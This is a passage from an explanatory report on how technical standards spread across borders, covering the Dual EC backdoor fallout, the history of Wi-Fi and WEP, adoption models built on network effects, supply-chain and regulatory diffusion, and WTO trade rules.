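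In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the altered version still passed. Nobody has publicly established who the intruder was. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new point could decrypt many customers' connections until Juniper disclosed the change in December 2015. The researchers confirmed this by buying a device, installing a point of their own and decrypting its traffic. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing that the second generator never ran. Comparing outputs with a list of correct answers works well for AES, but it can't show whether somebody chose a constant in bad faith.

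### The 2014 review and NIST's new rules

NIST began reviewing its procedures in November 2013 and then asked its outside advisory board for an independent assessment. The board consulted seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer. It published its conclusions in July 2014 as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014). According to the meeting minutes, NIST admitted that its staff had asked whether they believed there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. They had concentrated on the designs they understood and left Dual EC largely to the NSA.

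The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where appropriate and be able to reject the NSA's advice. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, so that standards for ordinary and classified systems do not conflict. NIST doesn't have to follow their advice, but an agency with few specialists may find it hard to argue with one that has many. The committee advised NIST's managers to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it limited their independence, and one congressman, Alan Grayson, proposed abolishing it.

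NIST (2016) set out nine principles for its future work in NISTIR 7977, which Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described as an effort to rebuild trust. NIST promised to document where its algorithms come from, ask for precise claims about their security, and not knowingly conceal weaknesses. It also promised to make every effort to ensure that outside contributions do not compromise security. It had already told the reviewers that it would start naming the NSA as a contributor wherever the agency had helped. Another principle commits NIST to standards that other countries will accept, because American companies build them into products they sell abroad. These commitments are useful, but NIST still makes the final decision, and its legal duty to consult the NSA remained.

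### Did other countries go their own way?

The clearest loss came at ISO. In June 2013, three months before the press reports, the NSA had published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on security techniques, which had earlier accepted Dual EC. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel opposed the ciphers, and that some of them distrusted the NSA because of Dual EC. The agency offered to drop the weaker versions, but the subcommittee abandoned the proposal in 2018. Outside researchers had not found a practical attack on either full cipher. Delegates complained that the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough, which might have mattered less to them if the ciphers had come from another designer. Another ISO/IEC group still included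 both ciphers in standards for radio tags later that year.

China's separate encryption standards are harder to attribute to the affair. China had regulated commercial encryption since 1999 and published its own block cipher, now called SM4, in 2006, long before Snowden's disclosures. ISO added SM4 to its international standard in 2021, alongside AES. In February 2025, about six months after NIST published its first post-quantum standards, a Chinese institute invited researchers worldwide to propose post-quantum algorithms. Fear of American back doors may be one motive, but China also wants to depend less on foreign technology. Whatever the motive, a manufacturer may need to support Chinese algorithms as well as NIST's to sell to some Chinese customers.

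South Korea's independence also began earlier, with a cipher called SEED that it developed in 1998, before the United States relaxed its export rules. Its post-quantum competition ended in January 2025 with four winners. Three rely on lattices, the same broad family of mathematical problems behind FIPS 203 and FIPS 204, so Korean engineers have not rejected NIST's technical direction.

The scandal barely affected AES. TLS 1.3, which internet engineers completed in 2018, still requires software to support AES unless an application specifies otherwise. Distrust affected elliptic curves more, because the NSA had generated NIST's standard curves from unexplained starting values. The review heard of no known attack on these curves, but many developers switched to Curve25519, whose designer, Bernstein, had explained its parameters. In 2023, NIST approved a signature method based on Curve25519.

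Foreign cryptographers also kept entering NIST's contests. In 2023 NIST chose Ascon, a design led by researchers in Austria, for the same kind of small devices that Simon and Speck were meant for. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, who had written the history of the Dual EC back door, worked on the signature method that became FIPS 205. But in 2022 Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the post-quantum contest.

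## How did IEEE 802.11 become the world's wireless standard?

Wi-Fi spread without a purchasing requirement like the one that made US agencies buy validated encryption. The US government's main contribution to 802.11 came on 9 May 1985, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, opened three frequency bands to communication without a licence. Equipment had to stay below one watt and use "spread spectrum", a set of military techniques that spread a signal over a wider range of frequencies than it needs, which helps it withstand interference.

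Few people wanted these bands. Microwave ovens and garage door openers already used them, and some professionals called them the "garbage bands". A 1980 report for the FCC had found no strong demand from industry, according to *Unlicensed Innovation* (Lemstra and Hayes, 2008). Michael Marcus, the official who had suggested the idea, did not have wireless networks in mind. *Wi‐Fi and Bluetooth* (Marcus, 2009) explains that the decision was part of a programme to remove outdated technical rules. Within months, three top managers of the office responsible had gone, and the FCC had abolished Marcus's position.

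Regulators in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and China later opened frequencies for wireless networks too. Lemstra, Hayes and Groenewegen point out in *The Innovation Journey of Wi-Fi* that this created a global market. Otherwise, manufacturers would have needed a different radio for each country.

### From cash registers to a working group

NCR, an American maker of cash registers, led the push for a common standard. Department stores regularly rearranged their sales floors and had to pay for new wiring each time. NCR's engineers in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, found that a radio link could replace the cables and carry at least one million bits per second (1 Mbit/s). NCR also had reason to want an open standard, because its registers usually had to connect to IBM mainframes and its engineers had to work out IBM's proprietary protocols for themselves.

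NCR first tried to extend an existing IEEE standard. The group in charge of Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, was busy making Ethernet faster and voted against a wireless project. NCR and other companies then persuaded IEEE to set up a new working group, 802.11. It first met in September 1990 and elected Vic Hayes of NCR as its chair, a post he held for ten years.

Much of the history comes from people who took part. Hayes co-wrote *Unlicensed Innovation* and co-edited *The Innovation Journey of Wi-Fi*. *The Spirit of Wi-Fi* (Links, 2003) gives the most detailed account of the votes and business deals. Links ran NCR's wireless business, which later passed to AT&T, Lucent and Agere. He is frank about his own side's tactics but less reliable on why his competitors failed.

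### What 802.11 specifies

IEEE 802.11 covers two layers of a network. The physical layer defines which frequencies the radio uses and how it turns bits into a signal. The medium access control layer, or MAC, controls when each device may transmit. Nearby devices share a channel, and if two transmit at once, their signals collide and the receiver may be unable to read either.

On an Ethernet cable, a device can detect a collision while it is sending, and stop. A radio can't do this because its own signal drowns out everything else. At three metres, a signal is more than a billion times weaker than at the antenna that sent it, according to Jacquet's *The battle between Wi-Fi (IEEE) and HiperLAN (ETSI)*. 802.11 devices therefore try to avoid collisions. A device listens before it transmits, and if the channel is busy, it waits until the channel is free, then waits a random number of short time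 slots. If two laptops waiting for a third to finish draw 3 and 7, the first transmits after three slots. The second pauses its countdown with four slots left and resumes when the channel is free again. Before a long message, a device can also send a short request and wait for the receiver's permission, which tells the others to stay silent.

The method works only if all the devices follow the same rules and recognise each other's signals. A laptop that recognised only its own maker's signals would transmit while other makers' devices were transmitting. Two firms' products therefore need compatible radio signals as well as the same waiting rules, even if they never exchange data.

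The MAC also lets a laptop move between access points, the base stations that link wireless devices to the wired network. Battery-powered devices can sleep while the access point stores their data, a feature that Symbol Technologies wanted for its bar-code scanners. IBM proposed a design with a central controller, but the group preferred the plan from NCR, Symbol and Xircom, partly because it let two computers form a network on their own.

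The FCC's rules allowed two kinds of spread spectrum radio, and the members could not agree on which to use. In frequency hopping, the signal jumps between narrow channels. In direct sequence, the radio replaces each bit with a longer code and sends it over a wide channel. Neither received the 75% of votes it needed, so the 1997 standard included both. Two products could comply with 802.11 and still be unable to communicate, and they could even interfere with each other. Links thinks this confusion delayed the industry by several years. The standard's top speed was also only 2 Mbit/s, compared with 10 Mbit/s for ordinary Ethernet.

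### The vote on 802.11b

The group then began work on two faster radios that kept the same MAC. 802.11a would run at 54 Mbit/s in a band around 5 GHz, and 802.11b at 11 Mbit/s around 2.4 GHz. In the last round of voting on 802.11b, a small start-up's proposal beat one from Harris, a chipmaker, by 52 votes to 51 with one abstention. Harris's supporters argued that 52 out of 104 was not a majority. A manager from 3Com, one of those supporters, then complained that members had voted for their employers' interests instead of the best technology, and the meeting ended in chaos.

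Links admits there was some truth in this. Lucent's own proposal had already lost, and most of its supporters had backed the start-up to stop Harris, whose product was well under way, from getting a head start. The engineers voted as individuals but were not independent of their companies. The 75% rule still helped, because neither side could win without the other. Engineers from Harris and Lucent quickly designed a new scheme that gave neither firm an advantage, and six weeks later most members were ready to accept it. IEEE approved 802.11b in 1999.

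### HiperLAN and HomeRF

802.11 had rivals in Europe and the United States. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote two standards called HiperLAN, and a group of mostly American companies developed HomeRF for use in the home.

| Standard | Notable supporters | Top speed | First products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11b | Lucent, Harris, 3Com, Apple | 11 Mbit/s | 1999 |
| HiperLAN/1 | Apple at first, French public researchers | about 23 Mbit/s | none |
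| HiperLAN/2 | Ericsson, Nokia, Philips | similar to 802.11a | abandoned by 2003 |
| HomeRF | Proxim, Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Motorola | 1.6 Mbit/s, with up to 10 planned | 2000 |

HiperLAN/1, the European rival to 802.11, lost even though ETSI published it in 1995, two years before the first 802.11 standard. Jacquet, who helped design it, says that its target speed was too ambitious for affordable products of the time. A prototype shown to the European Commission in 1995 still had a wire between the transmitter and the receiver to keep them synchronised. ETSI had also written the GSM mobile phone standard before there were products, and GSM spread around the world. Jacquet attributes the difference to money. The market for wireless office networks was small, and companies with large budgets took little interest because nobody needed a licence to run one.

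Jacquet also claims some credit for Wi-Fi's success. He writes that HiperLAN's method of avoiding collisions did much better than 802.11's in simulations in 1994, and that the IEEE group hurriedly changed its own. Links calls HiperLAN/1 a "total waste". Both men are defending their own work, but they agree that no company brought a HiperLAN/1 product to market.

HiperLAN/2 used nearly the same radio as 802.11a, but its designers wrote a new MAC that could reserve capacity for voice and video and let European regulators control the power and choice of frequency. IEEE then started adding similar features to 802.11, which removed most of the reason to build HiperLAN/2 products.

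HomeRF's supporters included some of the largest firms in computing, so its failure is harder to attribute to weak backing. The consortium, founded in early 1997, promised cheap equipment that could also carry phone calls. When IEEE began work on 802.11b, HomeRF planned a faster version but first had to ask the FCC to reinterpret its frequency-hopping rules. By the time Intel and Proxim announced their products in 2000, Apple was selling an 802.11b card for $99, and HomeRF was no longer the cheap option. According to Links, Proxim's chief executive later admitted that Apple's launch had been the real blow.

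### Apple's laptops and the Wi-Fi label

In April 1998 Steve Jobs told Lucent's managers that he wanted a wireless card for $50 so Apple could sell it for $99. The card probably cost Lucent more than $100 to make. Lucent agreed to sell at 5% above cost because it expected to supply a card for every Apple laptop. Apple later made the card optional, which cut the expected volume to about a twentieth, and demanded the 11 Mbit/s version for the price of the 2 Mbit/s one. Links considered cancelling but went ahead because he had been trying to reach the PC market for years.

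Apple launched the card with its iBook laptop in 1999. Dell, Toshiba, Compaq, HP and IBM announced their own wireless products in the summer of 2000. Revenue at Links's business rose from $30 million in 1998 to $380 million in 2001, while much of the telecommunications industry was in crisis.

Products built to the same standard did not always work together. Two companies could each claim to follow 802.11b, find that their devices could not communicate, and blame each other. In 1999 Lucent, Harris, 3Com, Aironet, Symbol and Nokia founded the Wireless Ethernet Compatibility Alliance, now called the Wi-Fi Alliance. David Cohen, one of the founders, recalls in the Wi-Fi Alliance's *From niche to mainstream* (2024) that 802.11b matched Ethernet's speed, but "that wasn't enough" without interoperability.

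The Wi-Fi Alliance, a non-profit industry association, writes the tests. Independent laboratories run them, and products that pass can use the Wi-Fi label. The Alliance's founders gave control to a small board, which could act faster than IEEE's committees. Certification began in March 2000, and the Alliance had certified more than 2,500 products by March 2006. Shoppers could look for the label without having heard of 802.11, and a small manufacturer could use it to show that its card would work with a bigger firm's access points.

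### Patents and more frequencies

Unlike AES, 802.11 was not free to license. IEEE asked participating companies to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, without defining a fair price. Lucent's patent lawyers resisted at first because they preferred to negotiate with each company separately. They gave in after several weeks, probably because the patents would have been worth little without the standard. The promise did not prevent lawsuits. Proxim later bought the start-up whose proposal had come out one vote ahead of Harris's, and Links says Proxim used the start-up's patents, among others, to sue much of the industry.

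Governments also opened more spectrum to wireless networks. In January 1997 the FCC opened frequencies around 5 GHz to unlicensed devices, under rules that would also allow HiperLAN products (*Report and Order for NII devices*, 1997). In 2003 the ITU's world radio conference allocated parts of the 5 GHz range to wireless networks internationally. The FCC was also prepared to follow IEEE's lead on technology. After a meeting in 2001, it told the IEEE group that it would approve a faster radio for the crowded 2.4 GHz band if IEEE developed one. IEEE then developed 802.11g, which brought 54 Mbit/s to the band that most existing equipment used. Manufacturers eventually built Wi-Fi into every laptop, so buyers no longer needed a separate card.

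### How WEP failed

The 1997 standard included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was supposed to make a wireless network about as private as a wired one. In January 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed that it did not. Their paper *Intercepting Mobile Communications* describes how an eavesdropper could read messages, alter them and insert new ones.

WEP uses the RC4 cipher, which experts then considered secure. RC4 turns a key into a long "keystream" of seemingly random bits. The sender combines the keystream with the message using XOR, the same operation AES uses with its subkeys. The receiver has the same key, so it can produce the same keystream and recover the message.

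The danger comes from using a keystream twice. Suppose a sender encrypts the messages 1100 and 1001 with the keystream 1010, which gives 0110 and 0011. An eavesdropper who combines these two results by XOR gets 0101, which is also the XOR of the original messages, because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper can guess that the first message was 1100, for example because it is a standard login prompt, they can XOR it with 0101 to recover the second message, 1001, without knowing the key.

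WEP's designers knew about this problem. They had each device combine the key with a 24-bit number for every packet, and send that number unencrypted so that the receiver could use it too. But a busy access point sending 5 Mbit/s in packets of 1,500 bytes would use all of the roughly 16.8 million possible numbers in about 11 hours, while a network might keep the same key for months. Some laptop cards made this worse by resetting the number to zero each time the user inserted them. The standard recommended changing the number for every packet but did not require it.

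Longer keys did not fix the flaw. WEP's keys had only 40 bits because of the American export rules that had also weakened DES abroad. Some manufacturers offered 104-bit keys, which were impractical to guess, but the 24-bit number stayed the same length. Borisov and colleagues concluded that "no compliant implementation can avoid" the flaw. No manufacturer could fix it alone, because a card that used a longer number would not have worked with other makers' WEP equipment. Two products with the same flaw could pass an interoperability test, and the flaw reached more networks as the standard spread.

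Researchers reported weaknesses in WEP in March and October 2000, when manufacturers had already built it into their products. In 2001, other researchers recovered the key from intercepted traffic. The AES candidates, by contrast, faced years of public attacks before NIST chose one. Jacquet blames WEP's flaws on the engineers who designed Wi-Fi, who he says "knew nothing about security". He says HiperLAN's designers nearly made a serious mistake too, but ETSI's security specialists stopped them.

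### The repair

IEEE began work on a replacement, 802.11i, but the industry needed something sooner. The Wi-Fi Alliance introduced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a temporary fix that many owners could install on existing equipment as a software update. From September 2003, the Alliance required WPA for all new certifications. Meanwhile, China wrote its own replacement, WAPI.

IEEE approved 802.11i in 2004, and that September the Wi-Fi Alliance launched WPA2, a certification based on the standard that uses AES encryption. Route Fifty's *New WiFi security adds strong encryption* (2004) reported that the first eight products came from six companies and had gone through six months of interoperability testing. AES made it possible to validate Wi-Fi equipment under FIPS 140, which federal buyers needed. The Alliance's managing director said many users had been "waiting on the sidelines" for 802.11i.

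WPA2 was optional for the first 18 months. Nearly 600 products had earned the certificate by 13 March 2006, when the Wi-Fi Alliance made it compulsory for all new certified products, according to the Alliance's *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products* (2006). Many manufacturers had therefore adopted the better encryption by choice, some presumably to reach government customers. The new rule required AES in every new product carrying the label, including cheap home equipment whose buyers were unlikely to ask which cipher it used.

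AES became compulsory a little over five years after the attack was published. The Alliance tests new models, so it can raise the standard for those but can't recall routers people already own, and their owners could keep using WEP until they replaced them. In 2018 the Alliance introduced another certificate, WPA3, which was also optional at first, and kept WPA2 compulsory.

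## By what mechanisms does one jurisdiction's standard spread?

Standards spread across borders by several mechanisms, and the most successful standards have usually benefited from more than one. AES and 802.11, for example, reached most of the world by different routes. Some mechanisms depend on what firms gain by adopting a standard, others on what governments buy, what laws cite or how standards bodies vote. A simple model of one firm's decision whether to adopt a standard makes it easier to see what each mechanism changes.

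### Network effects and the tipping point

A railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the connecting lines use it, an example from *Path Dependence*, an article on the economics of technology choice. Because of this network effect, a firm's decision depends on how many others have already adopted. The firm adopts a standard if

v + b × s > c

Here v is the stand-alone value, which is what the standard would be worth to the firm if nobody else used it, and b is the extra value the firm would get if everyone used it. The share of firms already using it is s, which is between 0 and 1, and the cost of adopting it is c.

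Suppose v is 2, b is 10 and c is 6. The left side exceeds 6 when s exceeds 0.4, so the tipping point is 40%. If 30% of firms use the standard, another firm would gain 5 at a cost of 6, so it doesn't adopt. Now suppose a government requires its suppliers to adopt, and this raises the share to 45%. A firm that sells nothing to the government would now gain 6.5, so it adopts too, and so do all the others. The government could then repeal its rule and no firm would drop the standard.

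| Share already using the standard | Gain to the next firm if b = 10 | Gain to the next firm if b = 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 5 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 45% | 6.5 | 2.45 | 6 |
| 100% | 12 | 3 | 6 |

The same purchasing rule achieves much less when the network effect is weak. If b is 1, a firm gains only half of what adoption costs it, even when every other firm has adopted, so the government's suppliers comply and no other firms follow. This is often the case with enforced standards.

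Real firms also differ, so adoption tends to come in waves. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 4 instead of being 2 for every firm, the tipping point falls to a third. When the purchasing rule lifts the share to 45%, every firm with a v above 1.5 adopts, which brings the share to at least 62.5%. At that level even a firm that sees no stand-alone value gains 6.25 from adopting, so the remaining firms adopt too.

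Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) uses the same elements to model competing sellers. In the model, buyers compare the price with a basic willingness to pay plus a value that depends on how large they expect the network to become. If buyers expect a product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it will dominate, even where other expectations would have produced a different winner. A firm facing the numbers above might therefore adopt at 30% if it were confident that the share would soon pass 40%, so a believable announcement can have some of the same effect as a purchasing rule.

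Katz and Shapiro also found that firms disagree about whether to make their products compatible. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it. NCR, whose cash registers had to connect to IBM's mainframes, fits this pattern.

### Why a better standard may fail to replace an old one

Network effects favor the standard people already use. When users can only switch gradually, the first to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, so each may wait for the others. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this "excess inertia". Newcomers can also rush to a new standard and strand the owners of older equipment. A temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently, and Apple's $99 card may have helped keep out HomeRF in this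 way.

The order in which people choose can also determine which technology wins. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer values their preferred technology at 9 more than the other, and each existing user of a technology adds 2 to its value. Once A is five users ahead, its lead is worth 10, so every later buyer chooses A, including those who prefer B. Even though preferences are evenly split, A has an 80% probability of winning if chance puts it just three users ahead.

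Arthur concluded that a market can become locked into an inefficient technology and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo this. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, gives the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video recorders as examples of inferior technologies that won. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute much of this literature, arguing that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that others treat as market failures. Lucent's deal with Apple gives them some support, since Lucent accepted a very thin margin to get wireless cards into laptops. But a company will make that kind of investment only if it expects a large enough profit, and no one owns the profits from an open standard as a whole.

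### Government purchasing

A government that buys a lot of equipment can change the market without regulating it. Cihon describes how the US Department of Defense does this with software. A project manager cites a standard in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and later uses it to judge whether the supplier has complied. A supplier that has paid to meet the standard then tends to sell the same version to everyone, as happened with AES.

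Other governments may then ask for the same thing. EU law requires public buyers to draw on European or international standards where these exist, and the World Trade Organization's optional agreement on government procurement encourages its parties to use international ones.

Government purchasing spreads a standard best when the government is a large customer, the requirement is easy to check, and officials can't easily waive it. Officials could easily waive the requirement to use DES. They can also weaken a requirement without waiving it. The Department of Defense tells its managers to tailor one widely used engineering standard to each project by removing requirements that are out of scope, so two contracts that cite the same document may require different things.

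Even a government with a large budget can't make a standard spread if other customers dislike it, as the failure of key escrow showed. Suppliers can make one version for the government and another for everyone else. In the model, the rule then raises s only within the government's share of the market, which may be too small to pass the tipping point.

### Citation in other countries' laws

Governments can also make a foreign standard binding by citing it in their own rules. According to Cihon, regulations in countries including Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea refer to international standards. The Safety of Life at Sea treaty, which governs merchant ships, also refers to ISO product standards, so a single citation reaches many countries.

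A government often has good reasons of its own to cite a foreign standard. Its exporters may already comply with it, and trade agreements encourage the government to use international standards. Some countries have imported standards as part of a plan for industrial growth. The World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025) describes how Japan copied ideas about quality from abroad and then improved on them, and how its national standards association helped spread them among manufacturers.

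Whether regulators make a standard compulsory seems to depend partly on who publishes it. As of 2019, Cihon had found regulations that made ISO standards compulsory but none that did so for IEEE standards. A regulator can defend an ISO standard by pointing out that its country's standards body had a vote on it, whereas IEEE gives countries no vote.

Citing a standard in law does little if the regulator has no inspectors or never punishes anyone. A law that names a particular edition may also keep that edition in force after engineers have found a flaw in it. If the law instead refers to whichever edition is current, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament.

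### From ISO and IEC to national bodies

A standard written in one country becomes easier for others to accept once ISO or IEC has approved it. National standards bodies can republish the text as a national standard, which regulators and public buyers can then cite as a domestic document. Firms in rival countries may also follow it. Cihon notes that Alibaba and Tencent use ISO's data security standards, as do Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

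A national standard can fail to spread through ISO because members vote it down, as they did with the NSA's Simon and Speck. Even an approved standard may not spread if ISO also approves its competitors. ISO members accepted both AES and China's SM4, so ISO's approval gives a manufacturer no reason to choose one over the other.

Approval also favors firms whose products already match the chosen text, because they pay nothing to comply while their competitors may have to redesign their products. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked why firms from some countries get their way more often. Technical merit rarely settles the question, because several designs can usually do the job. Büthe and Mattli also doubted that economic power was the main explanation. They thought the fit between a country's own standards system and the international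 one mattered most.

ISO and IEC expect each country to be represented by one national body. Most European countries have a single body that gathers the views of domestic industry, so their firms tend to hear of proposals early and arrive with an agreed position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of which compete, and ANSI, which represents the country at ISO, has limited authority over them. Büthe and Mattli's surveys of firms suggested that this fragmentation put American firms at a disadvantage. In accounting standards the positions were reversed, because the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe had a fragmented system.

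Dual EC fits the theory less well, because the American delegation persuaded ISO to replace its own draft with a US text. Expertise and a ready draft can apparently make up for a fragmented domestic system, at least on a specialised topic.

Poorer countries seldom participate enough in international standards work for these mechanisms to matter. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) lists 228 ISO and IEC technical committees and 525 delegates to ISO committee meetings in 2024 for national bodies in high-income countries, compared with 20 committees and 9 delegates for those in low-income countries.

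### Free code and default settings

Most programmers who need encryption download a library instead of writing their own, and they leave most of its settings alone. Free code reduces the cost of adopting, c in the model. If c falls from 6 to 1 while the stand-alone value stays at 2, a firm gains by adopting even if nobody else does, so there is no tipping point to reach. A default setting goes further, because users adopt the standard without deciding to. Dual EC reached RSA's customers this way, whereas Microsoft's library left it off by default, so users would have had to choose it.

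This mechanism depends on a few people whose choices reach many users, and it spreads bad choices as efficiently as good ones. It also works only for standards that programmers can write as code. A library can carry out AES correctly on every computer that runs it, but it can't make a company investigate accidents or train its staff. There may also be no one checking how people use a library. Cihon notes that TensorFlow and PyTorch, free libraries for building AI systems, became standards through use, but that the groups behind such software have no experience monitoring or enforcing a standard around the world.

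### Demands passed down supply chains

A manufacturer that buys parts from 500 companies can't easily inspect them all, but it can require each one to be certified to a standard. Those companies may then require the same of their own suppliers, including ones abroad. In the model this raises v, because adopting the standard now gives a firm access to a customer regardless of what other firms do.

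*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test whether ISO 9000, the family of quality management standards that includes ISO 9001, spreads from buyers to their suppliers. The results were consistent with part of its spread having happened this way. Firms may therefore adopt management practices from the countries they export to.

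To spread a standard to its suppliers, a customer must know who they are and be important enough to them to insist on it. Its influence tends to fade with each step along the supply chain, where firms are smaller and the customer may not know their names. Customers also differ in how much they want from suppliers beyond a certificate.

Supplier requirements are one of several reasons organisations use standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports 861 responses from organisations that use standards. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, while regulation and supplier demands explained much of the daily use. Small firms and European organisations made up most of the sample, and people who answer a survey about standards probably value them more than most people do.

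### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article for the way EU rules change what companies do outside Europe. The *de facto* Brussels effect works through the market, without action by any other government. A company that must follow a strict rule to sell in Europe follows it everywhere, because making one version of the product is cheaper than making two.

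Whether a firm applies an EU rule everywhere depends on how expensive it is to separate the markets, which Bradford discusses as "non-divisibility". Suppose a rule adds €2 to the cost of each unit, and a separate version for other markets would cost €10 million a year. A firm that sells 3 million units outside Europe would pay €6 million to apply the rule everywhere, so it makes a single version. A firm that sells 8 million would pay €16 million, so it is better off making two.

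Her other conditions include a market too large to abandon and a regulator with the expertise and power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually satisfies the others. They must also be tied to something a company can't easily move, such as European consumers, rather than its headquarters or money.

The legislative form, or *de jure* effect, occurs when other countries write similar rules into their own law. Companies sometimes encourage this, because a firm that has paid to comply everywhere has a reason to lobby its home government to impose the same cost on competitors that sell only there. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a global agreement to ban ozone-depleting chemicals after American environmental regulation restricted the company, so that its foreign competitors would face similar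 limits. He also saw Europe's General Data Protection Regulation spreading in this way by 2019.

Bradford writes about law, but a technical standard can spread with the law it supports. If meeting a harmonised standard is the easiest way to prove compliance in Europe, a firm that makes one version of its product for the world applies that standard everywhere it sells. A country that copies the law may also adopt the standard, or it may copy only the general duty and leave local engineers to write their own standard.

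Companies can avoid the market form by withholding a product from Europe or selling a separate version there. A separate version is often cheap for software, because the provider can switch features on or off by country. The market form also fails if another large market has incompatible requirements, because no single version can then meet both sets.

### How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are better examples than 802.11 of how trade and outside pressure can spread a standard without strong network effects, because certified factories don't have to connect to each other as Wi-Fi devices do. ISO 9001 requires an organisation to set out how it controls quality, check the results and correct what goes wrong. ISO 14001 applies a similar approach to the environment but doesn't limit how much a factory may pollute. Cihon treats ISO 9001 as partly a network standard, because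 a familiar certificate makes it easier for firms in different countries to sign contracts. He classes ISO 14001 as an enforced standard.

Guler, Guillén and MacPherson (2002), in *Global competition, institutions, and the diffusion of organizational practices*, tracked ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 and found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of pressure on firms to certify. Countries that traded heavily with each other influenced one another's adoption, and firms imitated competitors in countries with a similar place in world trade. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* examined 130 countries from 1995 to 2001 and found that exports to the European Union, the presence of multinationals and former colonial ties to Europe helped ISO 9000 spread.

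ISO 14001 is the harder test, because certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility and much of the benefit goes to the facility's neighbours. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries over seven years and found that firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Trade could therefore encourage firms to adopt the standard, despite the common fear that it starts a "race to the bottom", in which countries relax their environmental rules to attract business. It gave no such encouragement where a country's main customers showed little interest in ISO 14001.

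These studies compare countries over time, so they can't fully separate the influence of trade from other changes that made firms want certificates. Still, three groups of researchers using different data found that adoption followed commercial ties, as the supply-chain explanation predicts.

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001. The ISO 9001 total appears to have risen by 76% from 837,978 in 2023, but better counting probably explains most of the increase. The figures come from a database run by the International Accreditation Forum, and IAF (2025) reported that certifiers added more than 1.4 million certificates to it during the 12 months they were given to comply with a new rule. ISO (2014) had warned that its totals fluctuate from year to year.

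### Certified firms that follow the standard loosely

A certificate count also doesn't show how closely firms follow the standard. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 certificates and found wide differences in how seriously they applied it. Firms followed the standard more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish a lapse. Where customers only wanted to see the certificate, a firm could save money by keeping the procedures on file and doing much of its work as before. The survey covered only China, but firms have the same incentive wherever customers check only the certificate.

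Network standards are much harder to follow loosely than standards checked by audits. A program that gets one step of AES wrong produces data that nobody else can decrypt, so customers notice at once. If a certified factory stops following its environmental procedures, nobody outside may notice until the next audit, which may be months away and whose date the managers know.

It is therefore uncertain how much ISO 14001 has helped the environment. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) noted that researchers still disagreed about whether such voluntary programmes reduced pollution among the firms that joined. Cihon credits the standard with reaching mid-ranking firms that don't compete on their environmental record, but says it has clearly not solved the larger problems.

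A more favourable estimate appeared with the standard's new edition in April 2026. According to EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada found that a 1% increase in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. Both organisations are national standards bodies with an interest in the result. The figure is also a correlation, and more firms may apply for certificates in countries where firms are investing in cleaner equipment.

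## What can trade law do, and what did the WAPI dispute show?

Trade law can oblige a government to adopt a foreign standard, though governments usually do so because the standard suits their own firms or regulators. Since 1995, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) has required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their technical rules on international standards. This is meant to stop them from using such rules as a hidden form of protection. For example, a government could keep out foreign kettles without a tariff by requiring a plug that only local factories make.

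In 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard, and the United States objected that this broke WTO rules.

### What the TBT Agreement requires

Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to technical regulations, which are compulsory. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a government must use it as a basis for its regulation, unless the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. The article's examples of possible reasons are climate, geography and technological problems. A very humid country, for instance, might need stricter rules on electrical insulation than the international standard contains.

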